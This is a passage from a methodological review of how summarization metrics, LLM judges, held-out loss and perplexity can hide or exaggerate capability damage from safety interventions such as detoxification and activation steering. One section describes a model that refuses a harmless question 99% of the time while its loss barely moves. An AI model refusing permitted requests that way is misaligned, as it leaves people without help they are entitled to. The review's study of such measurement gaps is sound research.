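Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found that new systems typically beat earlier ones by about 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on the CNN/Daily Mail data. But validation studies usually include systems that are 5 or 10 points apart. Such pairs are easy to rank, so, like the outliers in translation, they can make a metric look better than it is for the comparisons researchers make in practice.

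They recalculated Kendall's tau for SummEval's relevance ratings and for REALSumm, using only pairs of systems with similar metric scores. REALSumm covers 25 systems, and its human scores measure how much of the important content a summary includes.

| Metric and dataset | All pairs | Close pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 (less than 0.5 points apart) |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 (less than 0.5 points apart) |
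| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 (closest fifth of pairs) |

In pairwise terms, ROUGE's accuracy on SummEval drops from about 72% to 54%, where a coin would get 50%. BERTScore keeps more of its value, with about 71% on close pairs. (Its tau over all pairs is much higher here than in the earlier table. Deutsch and colleagues scored the whole test set instead of the 100 rated articles, which may explain part of the difference.)

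Scoring more summaries wouldn't bring ROUGE closer to human judgments. Using all 11,490 articles in the test set reduced the variance of the metrics' scores by about 99% and made their rankings almost constant, but ROUGE's ranking was still almost unrelated to the human one.

But human rankings of such close systems may also be unreliable. When Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of articles, the human rankings agreed with each other only up to a tau of 0.80 to 0.85. The closest fifth of system pairs on SummEval also contains only 24. The researchers call these figures their best estimates and say that definitive conclusions may be out of reach. The result gives a safety researcher no good reason to trust a half-point change in ROUGE, or the absence of one, though it doesn't show that ROUGE is useless for close systems.

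### When people prefer the lower score

Researchers generally took a ROUGE gap of five points or more between systems to reflect human preferences, until *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) found a larger gap in favor of the system people liked less.

"News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3" compared three models. GPT-3 received only an instruction to summarize the article in a given number of sentences. BRIO had been trained on thousands of articles paired with reference summaries, and T0 had been trained on many tasks, including standard summarization datasets. For each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles, three crowd workers picked the best and worst summaries, and the majority vote determined the result. The automatic scores were computed on older articles from the standard test sets.

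| | GPT-3 | BRIO | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN: people's best / worst (%) | 58 / 9 | 36 / 24 | 8 / 67 |
| CNN: ROUGE-L | 24.7 | 31.4 | 28.5 |
| CNN: BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.859 |
| BBC: people's best / worst (%) | 57 / 15 | 20 / 56 | 30 / 29 |
| BBC: ROUGE-L | 20.6 | 41.0 | 35.8 |
| BBC: BERTScore | 0.869 | 0.901 | 0.896 |

For the BBC articles, both metrics ranked the three models in the opposite order from people. Part of that reversal may be because the metrics were computed on different articles from the ones used in the human study. The BBC training data had the first sentence of every article removed, and BRIO often wrote nonsense when it received complete articles. Goyal and colleagues repaired those summaries by hand before showing them to people, but BRIO probably still worked better on the test set than in the human study. They describe no such problem for CNN, where people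 also preferred GPT-3 despite its lower ROUGE scores.

Their explanation is that BRIO had learned to imitate the references and GPT-3 hadn't. On CNN articles, GPT-3 covered more of the story with fewer names and figures. The reference-free metrics tested also fell short, as none matched the human ranking of the systems on both datasets. Some had been trained on reference summaries, and others had been developed on the output of older systems.

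The human preference for GPT-3 was not overwhelming. The three workers unanimously chose it as best for fewer than 30% of the articles, and their written reasons showed that they valued different things. Still, the preference was far too strong to be consistent with GPT-3's seven-point deficit in ROUGE.

In safety research, a metric can therefore fall even when an intervention has not made the model less capable. Suppose an intervention makes a model write longer, more general sentences, which readers like just as much but which resemble the references less. ROUGE then falls although quality has not changed. An intervention can also damage a model while moving its style towards the references, and the gain in overlap can hide the damage. A reference-based score is most reliable when both versions of the model write in the same style, which researchers would have to check.

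### Language models as judges of summaries

LLM judges can evaluate summaries without a reference. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested five such judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets ranging from Chinese novels to European laws. For each source, people and judges ranked six summaries, one written by a person and five by the same models that served as judges. Judges and people agreed on 71.5% to 84.2% of pairs of summaries, depending on the judge and the quality being judged, and Kendall's tau ranged from 0.61 to 0.78.

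This is a good result because the agreement is on single summaries, where translation metrics do poorly. Some of the comparisons were easy, though, because a third of the pairs included the human summary, which crowd workers ranked above each model's summary 66% to 90% of the time. The judges favoured the human summaries slightly more strongly, with win rates of 70% to 95%, excluding each judge's verdicts on its own summaries. So a judge can get the direction of a difference right but exaggerate its size.

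Rating qualities separately was also useful. People rated the human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude higher on coherence. The judges showed a similar split. Liu and colleagues argue that a single overall preference can conflate polish with content. If an intervention removed information but kept the prose smooth, the loss might not show up in an overall preference.

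Smaller validations found similar results. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), which covers press releases about German court decisions, an automated judge's scores for ten model configurations had a rank correlation of 0.94 with human rankings, but the judge ranked one model fifth that people ranked third. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) compared a judge with three annotators on 240 items. The judge's correlation with the annotators' average was 0.71, and the annotators' correlations with each other were 0.72 to 0.78. This comparison favors the judge, because an average of three people's scores contains less noise than one person's and should be easier to match.

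Many validations of LLM judges use SummEval, but they don't always test the quality they name. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examined three papers that asked judges to rate fluency on that dataset. Only one used SummEval's definition, and its prompt also confused poor fluency with "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another gave no definition, and the third made up its own. Validations also use different human raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compares 17 open models with all eight SummEval raters, including the five crowd workers, whose scores agreed little with the experts'.

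### Steering a model while it writes summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, applied these metrics to models under activation steering. They steered four properties of summaries: topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. For each property, they took pairs of contrasting texts, recorded the model's activations on both and averaged the differences. The result is a steering vector $\mathbf{s}$. While the model writes, its activations $\mathbf{a}$ at a chosen layer become

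$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} + \lambda\,\mathbf{s},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and a negative value pushes the other way. They tried strengths from −5 to 5 on 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, which summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers.

The ordinary summaries contained almost no toxicity for steering to remove. The study is still informative because it damages models with a method that safety researchers also use, and tracks the damage with several metrics. ROUGE and BERTScore compared the summaries with references, while perplexity and Distinct-2, which measures the diversity of word or character pairs, were calculated without references.

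Quality fell substantially in all models at steering strengths beyond 2 in either direction. In Llama 8B, steering towards toxicity seriously damaged quality beyond a strength of 1, while ROUGE and BERTScore stayed stable under sentiment steering between −1.5 and 1.5. Word-level Distinct-2 changed most at moderate strengths, so the metrics were more consistent on the collapse than on where the decline began.

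As steering strength increased, models first invented facts that suited the steering, then fell into repetitive loops. In one example, the unsteered Llama 1B reported that people had criticised the airline Finnair over its statements about flying in Ukrainian airspace. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, the model wrote that Finnair "was praised" for reassuring passengers. For the larger Llama 8B, ROUGE and BERTScore barely changed up to that strength. Because the example comes from a different model, it doesn't prove that the metrics missed such inventions, but a summary can reverse a key point and still share most of its words with the reference.

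To validate the metrics, Braun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to rate 250 summaries for faithfulness and fluency on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages at selected strengths:

| Strength | Faithfulness (judge) | BERTScore | Fluency (judge) | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
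| 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Braun and colleagues conclude that the metrics correlate strongly with the judge. This holds over all 11 strengths, where the averages give a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between BERTScore and faithfulness and 0.98 between Distinct-2 and fluency. Over the five mildest settings, from −1 to 1, the correlations are only 0.64 and 0.76. Five points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the outlier effect probably explains much of the near-perfect correlations.

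The same drop in a metric can also accompany very different drops in quality. Between strengths 0 and 1, BERTScore falls by 0.06 and the judge's faithfulness rating by 0.01. Between 1.5 and 2, BERTScore again falls by 0.06 but faithfulness by 0.15, so no fixed conversion from BERTScore to quality would fit both ranges.

A change of style could explain some of the early decline. When Braun and colleagues prompted an unsteered model to stress the positive or negative side of a story, its summaries became slightly less similar to the references, which they attribute to the references' neutral tone. They also note that simpler language uses a smaller vocabulary and so repeats more words, which means Distinct-2 can fall without any damage. Prompting the original model to imitate the steered model's style would help to separate the effect of style from damage.

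Nobody in this study rated the summaries by hand. The validation shows that two metrics and a language model agree on severe damage, but it doesn't include ROUGE or perplexity. We still don't know whether readers would notice the effects of the mild settings.

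## The modified model's loss on existing text

ROUGE and COMET score text that a model has written, while held-out loss measures how well the modified model predicts text that people wrote. A loss of 2.37 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10.7. A model could become worse at predicting this text and still write well, or the reverse, so researchers need to check separately whether readers notice a difference in the model's writing when its loss changes.

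### Higher loss, similar ratings

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*) collected both kinds of evidence. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three ways to make its output less toxic.

One method filtered the training data. Perspective API, a classifier built for online comments, estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Welbl and colleagues dropped every document it scored above a chosen threshold and trained a new model on the rest. At the strictest threshold, 0.05, 22% of the documents remained. Another method filtered the output. The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first that a different classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic of the four if none qualified. The last method, PPLM, an early relative of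 activation steering, shifts the model's activations as the model writes, in a direction that a small classifier associates with less toxicity.

The automatic toxicity scores improved. For 87% of toxic prompts, the original model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25. The strictest data filtering reduced this share to 41%, and all three methods together reduced it to 8%.

Welbl and colleagues report the loss for the models trained on filtered data and for a smaller model trained on unfiltered data. They also tested these models on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict a word that depends on the wider passage:

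| Model | Loss on the least toxic web text | Loss on the most toxic web text | Loss on Wikipedia | LAMBADA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1 |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5 |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9 |
| Unfiltered, 417 million parameters | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9 |

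By the paper's estimate, the strictest filter raised the loss to roughly that of the unfiltered 417-million-parameter model, which is about a third of the size.

Human annotators found almost no difference between the original model's text and that of the modified versions. For each version, at least three annotators judged whether each of 300 continuations was grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt, answering "yes", "somewhat" or "no". The original model averaged 0.98, 0.98 and 0.92, and the version with the strictest data filtering averaged 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90. Across all seven modified versions, the averages for grammar and comprehensibility differed from the original model's by at most 0.01, and those for consistency by at most 0.04.

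The largest of these changes was an improvement in consistency under PPLM, from 0.92 to 0.96. But Welbl and colleagues removed PPLM's most repetitive continuations before annotation, so the ratings are weak evidence of how often PPLM degrades a model's language.

The LAMBADA results suggest that the loss did not exaggerate the damage, because the strictly filtered model's accuracy fell by 15 points on a task with definite answers. The annotators' three questions didn't cover this decline, since a paragraph can be grammatical, clear and on topic even if its writer has a poor grasp of long passages.

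The sampling method may also have hidden some of the damage. At each step, the models sampled only from the most probable tokens, which together held 90% of the probability. An intervention that makes a model give too much probability to thousands of unlikely tokens raises the loss, but this sampling method prevents the model from generating most of them.

The published ratings lack a useful control: text from the 417-million-parameter model, which is a third of the original's size. If annotators had rated its text as highly as the original's, we would know that their questions couldn't detect the difference between the two models. If they had rated it lower, the filtered model's good ratings would be better evidence that filtering hadn't made its text worse.

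### Which text the loss rises on

The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the least toxic web text and by 0.90 on the most toxic. A model that predicts insults badly is less likely to write them, so part of the larger rise is the filter's intended effect rather than a capability cost.

Some of it may still be a cost. Welbl and colleagues also trained a toxicity classifier on each model's internal representations, and the F1 score was 0.78 for the original model and 0.73 for the strictly filtered one. This drop might matter to a developer who wanted to use the model to moderate comments.

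Toxic text distorts the average loss more in some evaluation sets than in others. About 0.6% of C4's documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, so a rise of 0.90 in their loss adds about 0.005 to the overall loss. In GPT-2's training data the share was 4.3%, and the same rise would add about 0.04. Reporting the loss separately for toxic and harmless text avoids this distortion.

Even the loss on harmless text can be misleading. Filtering at 0.1 lowered LAMBADA accuracy by six points and raised the loss on Wikipedia by 0.10, but it raised the loss on the least toxic web pages by only 0.02. A researcher who had measured only those pages would have reported almost no decline in capability. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and the filter may have removed more text that resembles fiction than text that resembles an ordinary web page, though Welbl and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

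### Dialects and identity terms

Toxicity classifiers often give high toxicity scores to harmless text that mentions a minority or uses a minority's dialect. Perspective API gave scores above 0.5 to 27.9% of a sample of tweets in African-American English, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-Aligned English. A developer who filters training data with such a classifier removes harmless text along with the abuse, so the model learns less about that harmless text.

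Welbl and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Data filtering raised the loss more for sentences about actresses than for those about male actors, although the original model had predicted both equally well. It also raised the loss more for tweets in African-American English, which the original model already predicted worse. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

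*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports larger differences with a version of GPT-2. Detoxifying the model with PPLM raised its perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Loss per token rose by 0.74 and 1.46 respectively. Some of the increase probably comes from a change of domain, since Xu and colleagues trained the detoxification methods on news-site comments and tested them on tweets. That could explain why both increases are large, but it doesn't obviously explain why one is twice the other.

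An overall average would hide this difference. If tweets with identity terms made up 1% of the evaluation set, the extra loss on them would raise the average by less than 0.01.

Xu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare continuations from each detoxified model with the original model's, and the workers did notice a decline. More than 80% of them found the output of one method, GeDi, less relevant to the topic than the original model's. All the methods did worse when the prompt was in African-American English. The side-by-side comparison may have made differences easier to see than the separate ratings that Welbl and colleagues used, but the two studies also used different models, prompts and settings.

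Two of the methods show how loosely loss and fluency can be connected, because ranking them by perplexity gives the wrong order for their effect on fluency. Output filtering returned the least toxic of ten continuations. Xu and colleagues treat its perplexity as unchanged, because the filter acts only after the model has written its text, yet crowd workers rated the result as less fluent than the original. Further training on harmless comments raised perplexity, but it was the only method whose output the crowd workers didn't rate as less fluent.

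The classifiers' bias also affects the measured benefit of detoxification. Welbl and colleagues compared Perspective scores with human toxicity ratings for continuations of toxic prompts, using only continuations that scored above 0.75. The rank correlation was 0.65 for the original model but only 0.13 after the strictest data filtering. Of the filtered model's continuations with scores above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", up from 4.1% for the original. The safety score therefore had differential error, since it was a reasonable guide to the original model's worst output but a poor guide to the filtered model's.

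### How a filter can nearly remove a topic without raising the loss

Welbl and colleagues prove that some damage hardly affects the loss at all. Suppose a filter reads each document that a model has finished and accepts it with a probability that depends on the content. If the filter rejects the document, the model writes another, and this continues until one passes. Let $p(x)$ be the original probability of document $x$ and $c(x)$ the filter's chance of accepting it. The filtered system then produces $x$ with probability

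$$p_{\text{filtered}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average chance of acceptance over everything the model writes. $Z$ can't exceed 1, so dividing by it never makes the result smaller. If the filter gives every document at least a chance $\varepsilon$ of acceptance, it follows that

$$p_{\text{filtered}}(x) \ge \varepsilon\, p(x).$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the document's probability, divided by its number of tokens, $n$. Applying this to both sides gives

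$$\text{loss}_{\text{filtered}} \le \text{loss}_{\text{original}} - \frac{1}{n}\ln \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and documents of 100 tokens, the average loss per token can rise by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046. With documents of 1,000 tokens, the limit is 0.0046. The limit is lower for longer documents because the rejection adds to the loss only once per document, and the average spreads that increase over all the tokens.

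Xu and colleagues mention a Microsoft chatbot, Zo, that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Suppose that 5% of a model's documents are about Islam, and that a filter accepts only 1% of these but every document on any other subject. The share of documents about Islam then falls from one in 20 to about one in 1,900. Anyone who used the system would notice. But if the evaluation set has the same mix of topics as the original model and its documents are 100 tokens long, the average loss rises by only 0.002. The mildest of the data filters raised the loss on Wikipedia by about 30 times as much.

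The same arithmetic applies to over-refusal. Suppose a model used to answer a harmless question but now begins 99% of its replies with a refusal. If it still continues normally when given the first words of a helpful answer, only those first words become less probable. On a helpful answer of 500 tokens, the average loss per token rises by only about 4.6/500, or 0.009, even though the model has become nearly useless for that question.

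The guarantee holds only if $\varepsilon$ is above zero, because the loss is infinite on any kind of document the filter never accepts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. Xu and colleagues found that perplexities were nearly infinite at GeDi's default strength, so they measured perplexity at a strength 100 times lower. Loss is thus extremely sensitive to the difference between "almost never" and "never", which few readers could detect, but not to the difference between "always" and "one time in a hundred".

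These results concern filters on a model's output, but Welbl and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate the filtered output perfectly would have the same small rise in loss and the same gaps in its subject matter. Real training doesn't produce perfect imitation, and their data filters raised the loss by much more. They advise treating a large rise in loss on text about some group as evidence of harm, but not treating a small rise as evidence that there is none.

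### Single mistakes and misplaced confidence

Averaging can also hide a mistake in a single token. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones. The proof covers decoder-only Transformers (the design behind most current language models) that encode token positions in the usual ways.

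In these models, changing one symbol of a long enough input hardly changes the output probabilities. If a model confidently copies a long row of zeros, it will therefore also write all zeros when one symbol in the row is a one. The copy is wrong, but the model gave a low probability to only one of the correct symbols. If the string has 1,000 symbols, and the model gave that symbol a probability of 0.001 and was almost certain of the rest, the average loss per symbol is about 6.9/1,000, or 0.007. As the string gets longer, the loss on the miscopied string approaches the loss on the correctly copied one. Veličković and colleagues saw the same trend, with some noise, in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

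The proof shows that any model that confidently copies some very long string must have such failures. It doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use, but many serious errors in ordinary text are also only a token or two long, such as a wrong dose or a missing "not".

Their other result concerns confidence. Take a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$, and is right in a share $a$ of cases. Its loss is

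$$L = -a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c).$$

The first term covers the questions it gets right and the second those it gets wrong. A confident mistake is expensive, because $-\ln(1-c)$ grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1. Here are four such models:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 85% | 99% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.64 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

The second model is right more often than the first but has a higher loss. At 99% confidence, a model would need an accuracy of about 89% to match the first model's loss of 0.50. The last two rows are more worrying for safety research, because an intervention that turned the third model into the fourth would reduce accuracy by five percentage points but improve the loss.

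This formula assumes that confidence never varies, which isn't true of real models. Veličković and colleagues therefore also trained a small Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and compared copies saved every 100 training steps. On new strings of up to 16 symbols, the lengths used in training, copies with a lower loss tended to perform better, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and performance. On strings of 128 symbols, the correlation was positive, so copies with a higher loss tended to do better, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses.

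A safety intervention may change a model's confidence, its accuracy or both. Researchers can partly separate the two by also reporting how often the model's most probable token is correct. That figure comes from the same calculation as the loss and doesn't change if the model only becomes more or less confident in the same choices.

### What loss does well

Loss still has advantages for comparing a model with its modified copy. Both models process identical text, so one can't benefit from an easier sample, and researchers need no references, raters or judge. Each token also provides a measurement, so the comparison can be very precise. If the difference in loss between the two models varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1, a million tokens give a standard error of about 0.001, or somewhat more because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. Few other scores can detect such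 small changes with so little effort. But, as with ROUGE on close systems, this precision can establish that a difference in score is real without showing that readers would notice it.

Researchers can also express a rise in loss as an equivalent reduction in model size. They train unmodified models of several sizes and find the size at which the loss matches the modified model's. The gap between this effective size and the modified model's true size is the measure of lost capability. "This filter raises the loss as much as removing two thirds of the parameters would" is much easier to weigh against a safety benefit than "this filter raises the loss by 0.2".

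Welbl and colleagues trained unmodified models of only two sizes, but that is enough for a rough version. If loss and accuracy change in a straight line with the logarithm of the model's size, their figures imply these effective sizes for the filtered models, all of which really have 1.4 billion parameters:

| Filter | By loss on the least toxic web text | By loss on Wikipedia | By LAMBADA accuracy |
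|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 0.1 | 1.3 billion | 1.0 billion | 0.6 billion |
| 0.05 | 0.6 billion | 0.5 billion | below 0.4 billion |

The three estimates agree for the mildest filter, with only a small reduction in effective size. For the filter at 0.1, they range from almost no reduction to a reduction of more than half the parameters. Effective size therefore depends on the text as much as the loss does, so any paper reporting it should identify the text used.

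A modified model's loss can also be converted into an amount of wasted computation. Training a model on a fixed amount of text takes computation roughly proportional to its number of parameters. If a modified model has the same loss as a model a third of its size, then by this measure about two thirds of the computation used to train it was wasted.

### The 2026 debate about perplexity as a yardstick

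In late 2026, the leading AI companies began to debate whether perplexity could measure the capability of whole models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's figures for loss on internal source code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems, as The Rupture Brief reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

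*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each further step. Pachocki suggested perplexity for measuring where such limits lie.

OpenAI's figures support taking small changes in loss seriously. Loss fell by only 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. A safety intervention that raised loss on the same code by 0.02 would reverse almost a tenth of that fall. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

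Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But a model's pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers reward it for good answers. Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

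| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but differ by up to 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

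According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number by changing how they design training or format the evaluation, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues also worry about manipulation but would still welcome a limit on perplexity as one measure among several.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the size of the effect for open-weight models. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or other data.

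Each company measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan compares only the trends of the two companies' curves and not their levels. This problem matters less for safety interventions, because a researcher can run the original and modified models on the same text. The comparison fails only if the intervention also changes how the model divides text into tokens, since the average loss per token then means something different for each version.

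Kaplan's point about later training matters more, because refusal training usually comes after pretraining, and a loss measured before it can't reflect any damage it does. Researchers can measure the finished model's loss instead, but training a model to act as an assistant changes how well it predicts ordinary web pages even without safety examples. A rise from the pretrained model's loss would combine the effects of assistant training and safety training. A fairer comparison is with a second assistant that had the same later training without the safety examples, and the test text should include good answers to harmless requests as well as web pages.

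## Perplexity of the generated text as a measure of fluency

Researchers usually judge a modified model's writing by computing the text's perplexity under a second model and treating a low value as a sign of fluency. *VISPA* (2026), which steers models towards chosen human values, reports a perplexity of 16.05 against 13.98 for the unsteered models and calls this minimal degradation, though it also reports how often the text was repetitive or gibberish. Using perplexity to measure fluency assumes that worse text is harder to predict, which is true of only some kinds of damage.

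### Why repetition lowers perplexity

Suppose the modified model is stuck and writes *the carrot is a carrot* again and again. The second model predicts each token from everything before it, so its probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Token | First time | Second time | Third time |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| carrot | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| is | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
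| a | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| carrot | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It falls from 37 for the first copy alone to 7.4 for two copies and 3.9 for three, because each new copy adds five tokens that were easy to predict.

Now suppose the model writes *the carrot tasted of rain* instead, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.001, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.001. The perplexity is 100, about 25 times that of the loop. Good writing often involves choosing among many suitable words, and the probability is divided among them. If 20 words would fit equally well, each can have a probability of at most 0.05, so whichever word the writer chooses looks improbable.

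Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time it is repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly sampled ones. It explains how loops start when a decoding method searches for the most probable continuation, because one repetition makes the next more likely. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace the tendency to training data, since models loop more when trained on more repetitive text.

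Holtzman and colleagues concluded that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, not the lowest possible one. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) tested models that rewrite AI-generated text in a human style. The human reference text had a perplexity of 23.69 under GPT-2, while the output of one model, Mistral-7B, had 9.03. Treating lower perplexity as always better would therefore rate Mistral-7B's output as far more fluent than the human text.

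### Length, repetition and punctuation

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured such effects on 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles that editors had marked as good or featured. They assumed all the passages were well written, computed perplexity with GPT-2 Large, and then altered the text in ways that should either make it worse or barely affect its quality.

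Repetition had the largest effect:

| Change to each passage | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | – |
| Last token repeated once | 235 | 70% |
| Last 5 tokens repeated once | 50 | 39% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 36 | 2% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

A single repeated token usually raised perplexity, as it should. The average still fell, probably because a few very short passages had very high perplexities that dropped sharply when the passage got longer. Averaging perplexities across outputs can therefore show an improvement even when most outputs got worse. Medians, or averages of log perplexity, are less sensitive to such outliers.

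Perplexity also depends on a text's length, even when nothing is repeated. Most passages under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, while perplexity was fairly stable for passages over 100 tokens. One pair of sentences about Nero had perplexities of 77 and 188 separately but 61 when joined. The opening words of a text are hard to predict because nothing comes before them, and they make up a larger share of the average in a short text. An intervention that makes answers shorter can therefore raise perplexity without making them less fluent. Giving the second model the user's prompt as context should reduce this effect but doesn't remove it.

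Punctuation also affected perplexity out of proportion to its importance for readers. On a slightly different selection of passages, removing only the final punctuation mark raised average perplexity from 169 to 280. When a study cuts off every output at a fixed number of tokens, many outputs will lack a final mark, and an intervention may change how many.

Wang and colleagues collected no human ratings. Their results show that perplexity changes with things that have little to do with quality, but they don't show how often these effects would reverse the ranking of two real models.

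### Forty-eight combinations of model and method

Macocco and colleagues tested perplexity on modified models in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, published in June 2026. They used three Qwen3 language models and SmolLM3, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each came in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which answers requests.

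The main task was to make a model write about a given concept, such as carrots, even though the prompt was as general as "Tell a story". There were 60 concepts. The researchers tried five methods:

- Prompting told the model that it specialised in the concept.
- Fine-tuning trained a small set of added parameters on 400 sentences about it.
- ITI, a steering method, shifted activations in a direction that a classifier had learned.
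- CAA, another steering method, added the average difference between activations on text with and without the concept.
- Linear AcT, the third steering method, transformed the activations so that their distribution resembled the one for text about the concept.

A second task was to remove toxicity from responses to prompts designed to provoke it. Steering removed toxicity better than prompting or fine-tuning did, but it was worse at adding concepts. When it did add one, the text usually became much less fluent, partly because the model repeated itself. On instruction-tuned models, steering had little effect on the subject of the text, and fluency stayed high.

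For each concept, model and method, the researchers generated 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens. They used the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 as an LLM judge to rate fluency as 0, 1 or 2, and computed perplexity with a smaller OLMo2 model. Including the unmodified models, this gave 48 averages, one for each of eight models under six conditions. Across these averages, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0.

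A much simpler score reached 0.81. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words:

$$\mathrm{TTR} = \frac{\text{different words}}{\text{all words}}.$$

The paper gives perplexities for some example texts. Adding their type-token ratios, with capital letters ignored, shows why the two scores diverge:

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
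| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| A literary sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun | 17.47 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

Perplexity ranks the loop as the best of the four texts and the short, grammatical question as the worst. Text from fine-tuned models also tended to have high perplexity because it was ornate. One model described a sound as like "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

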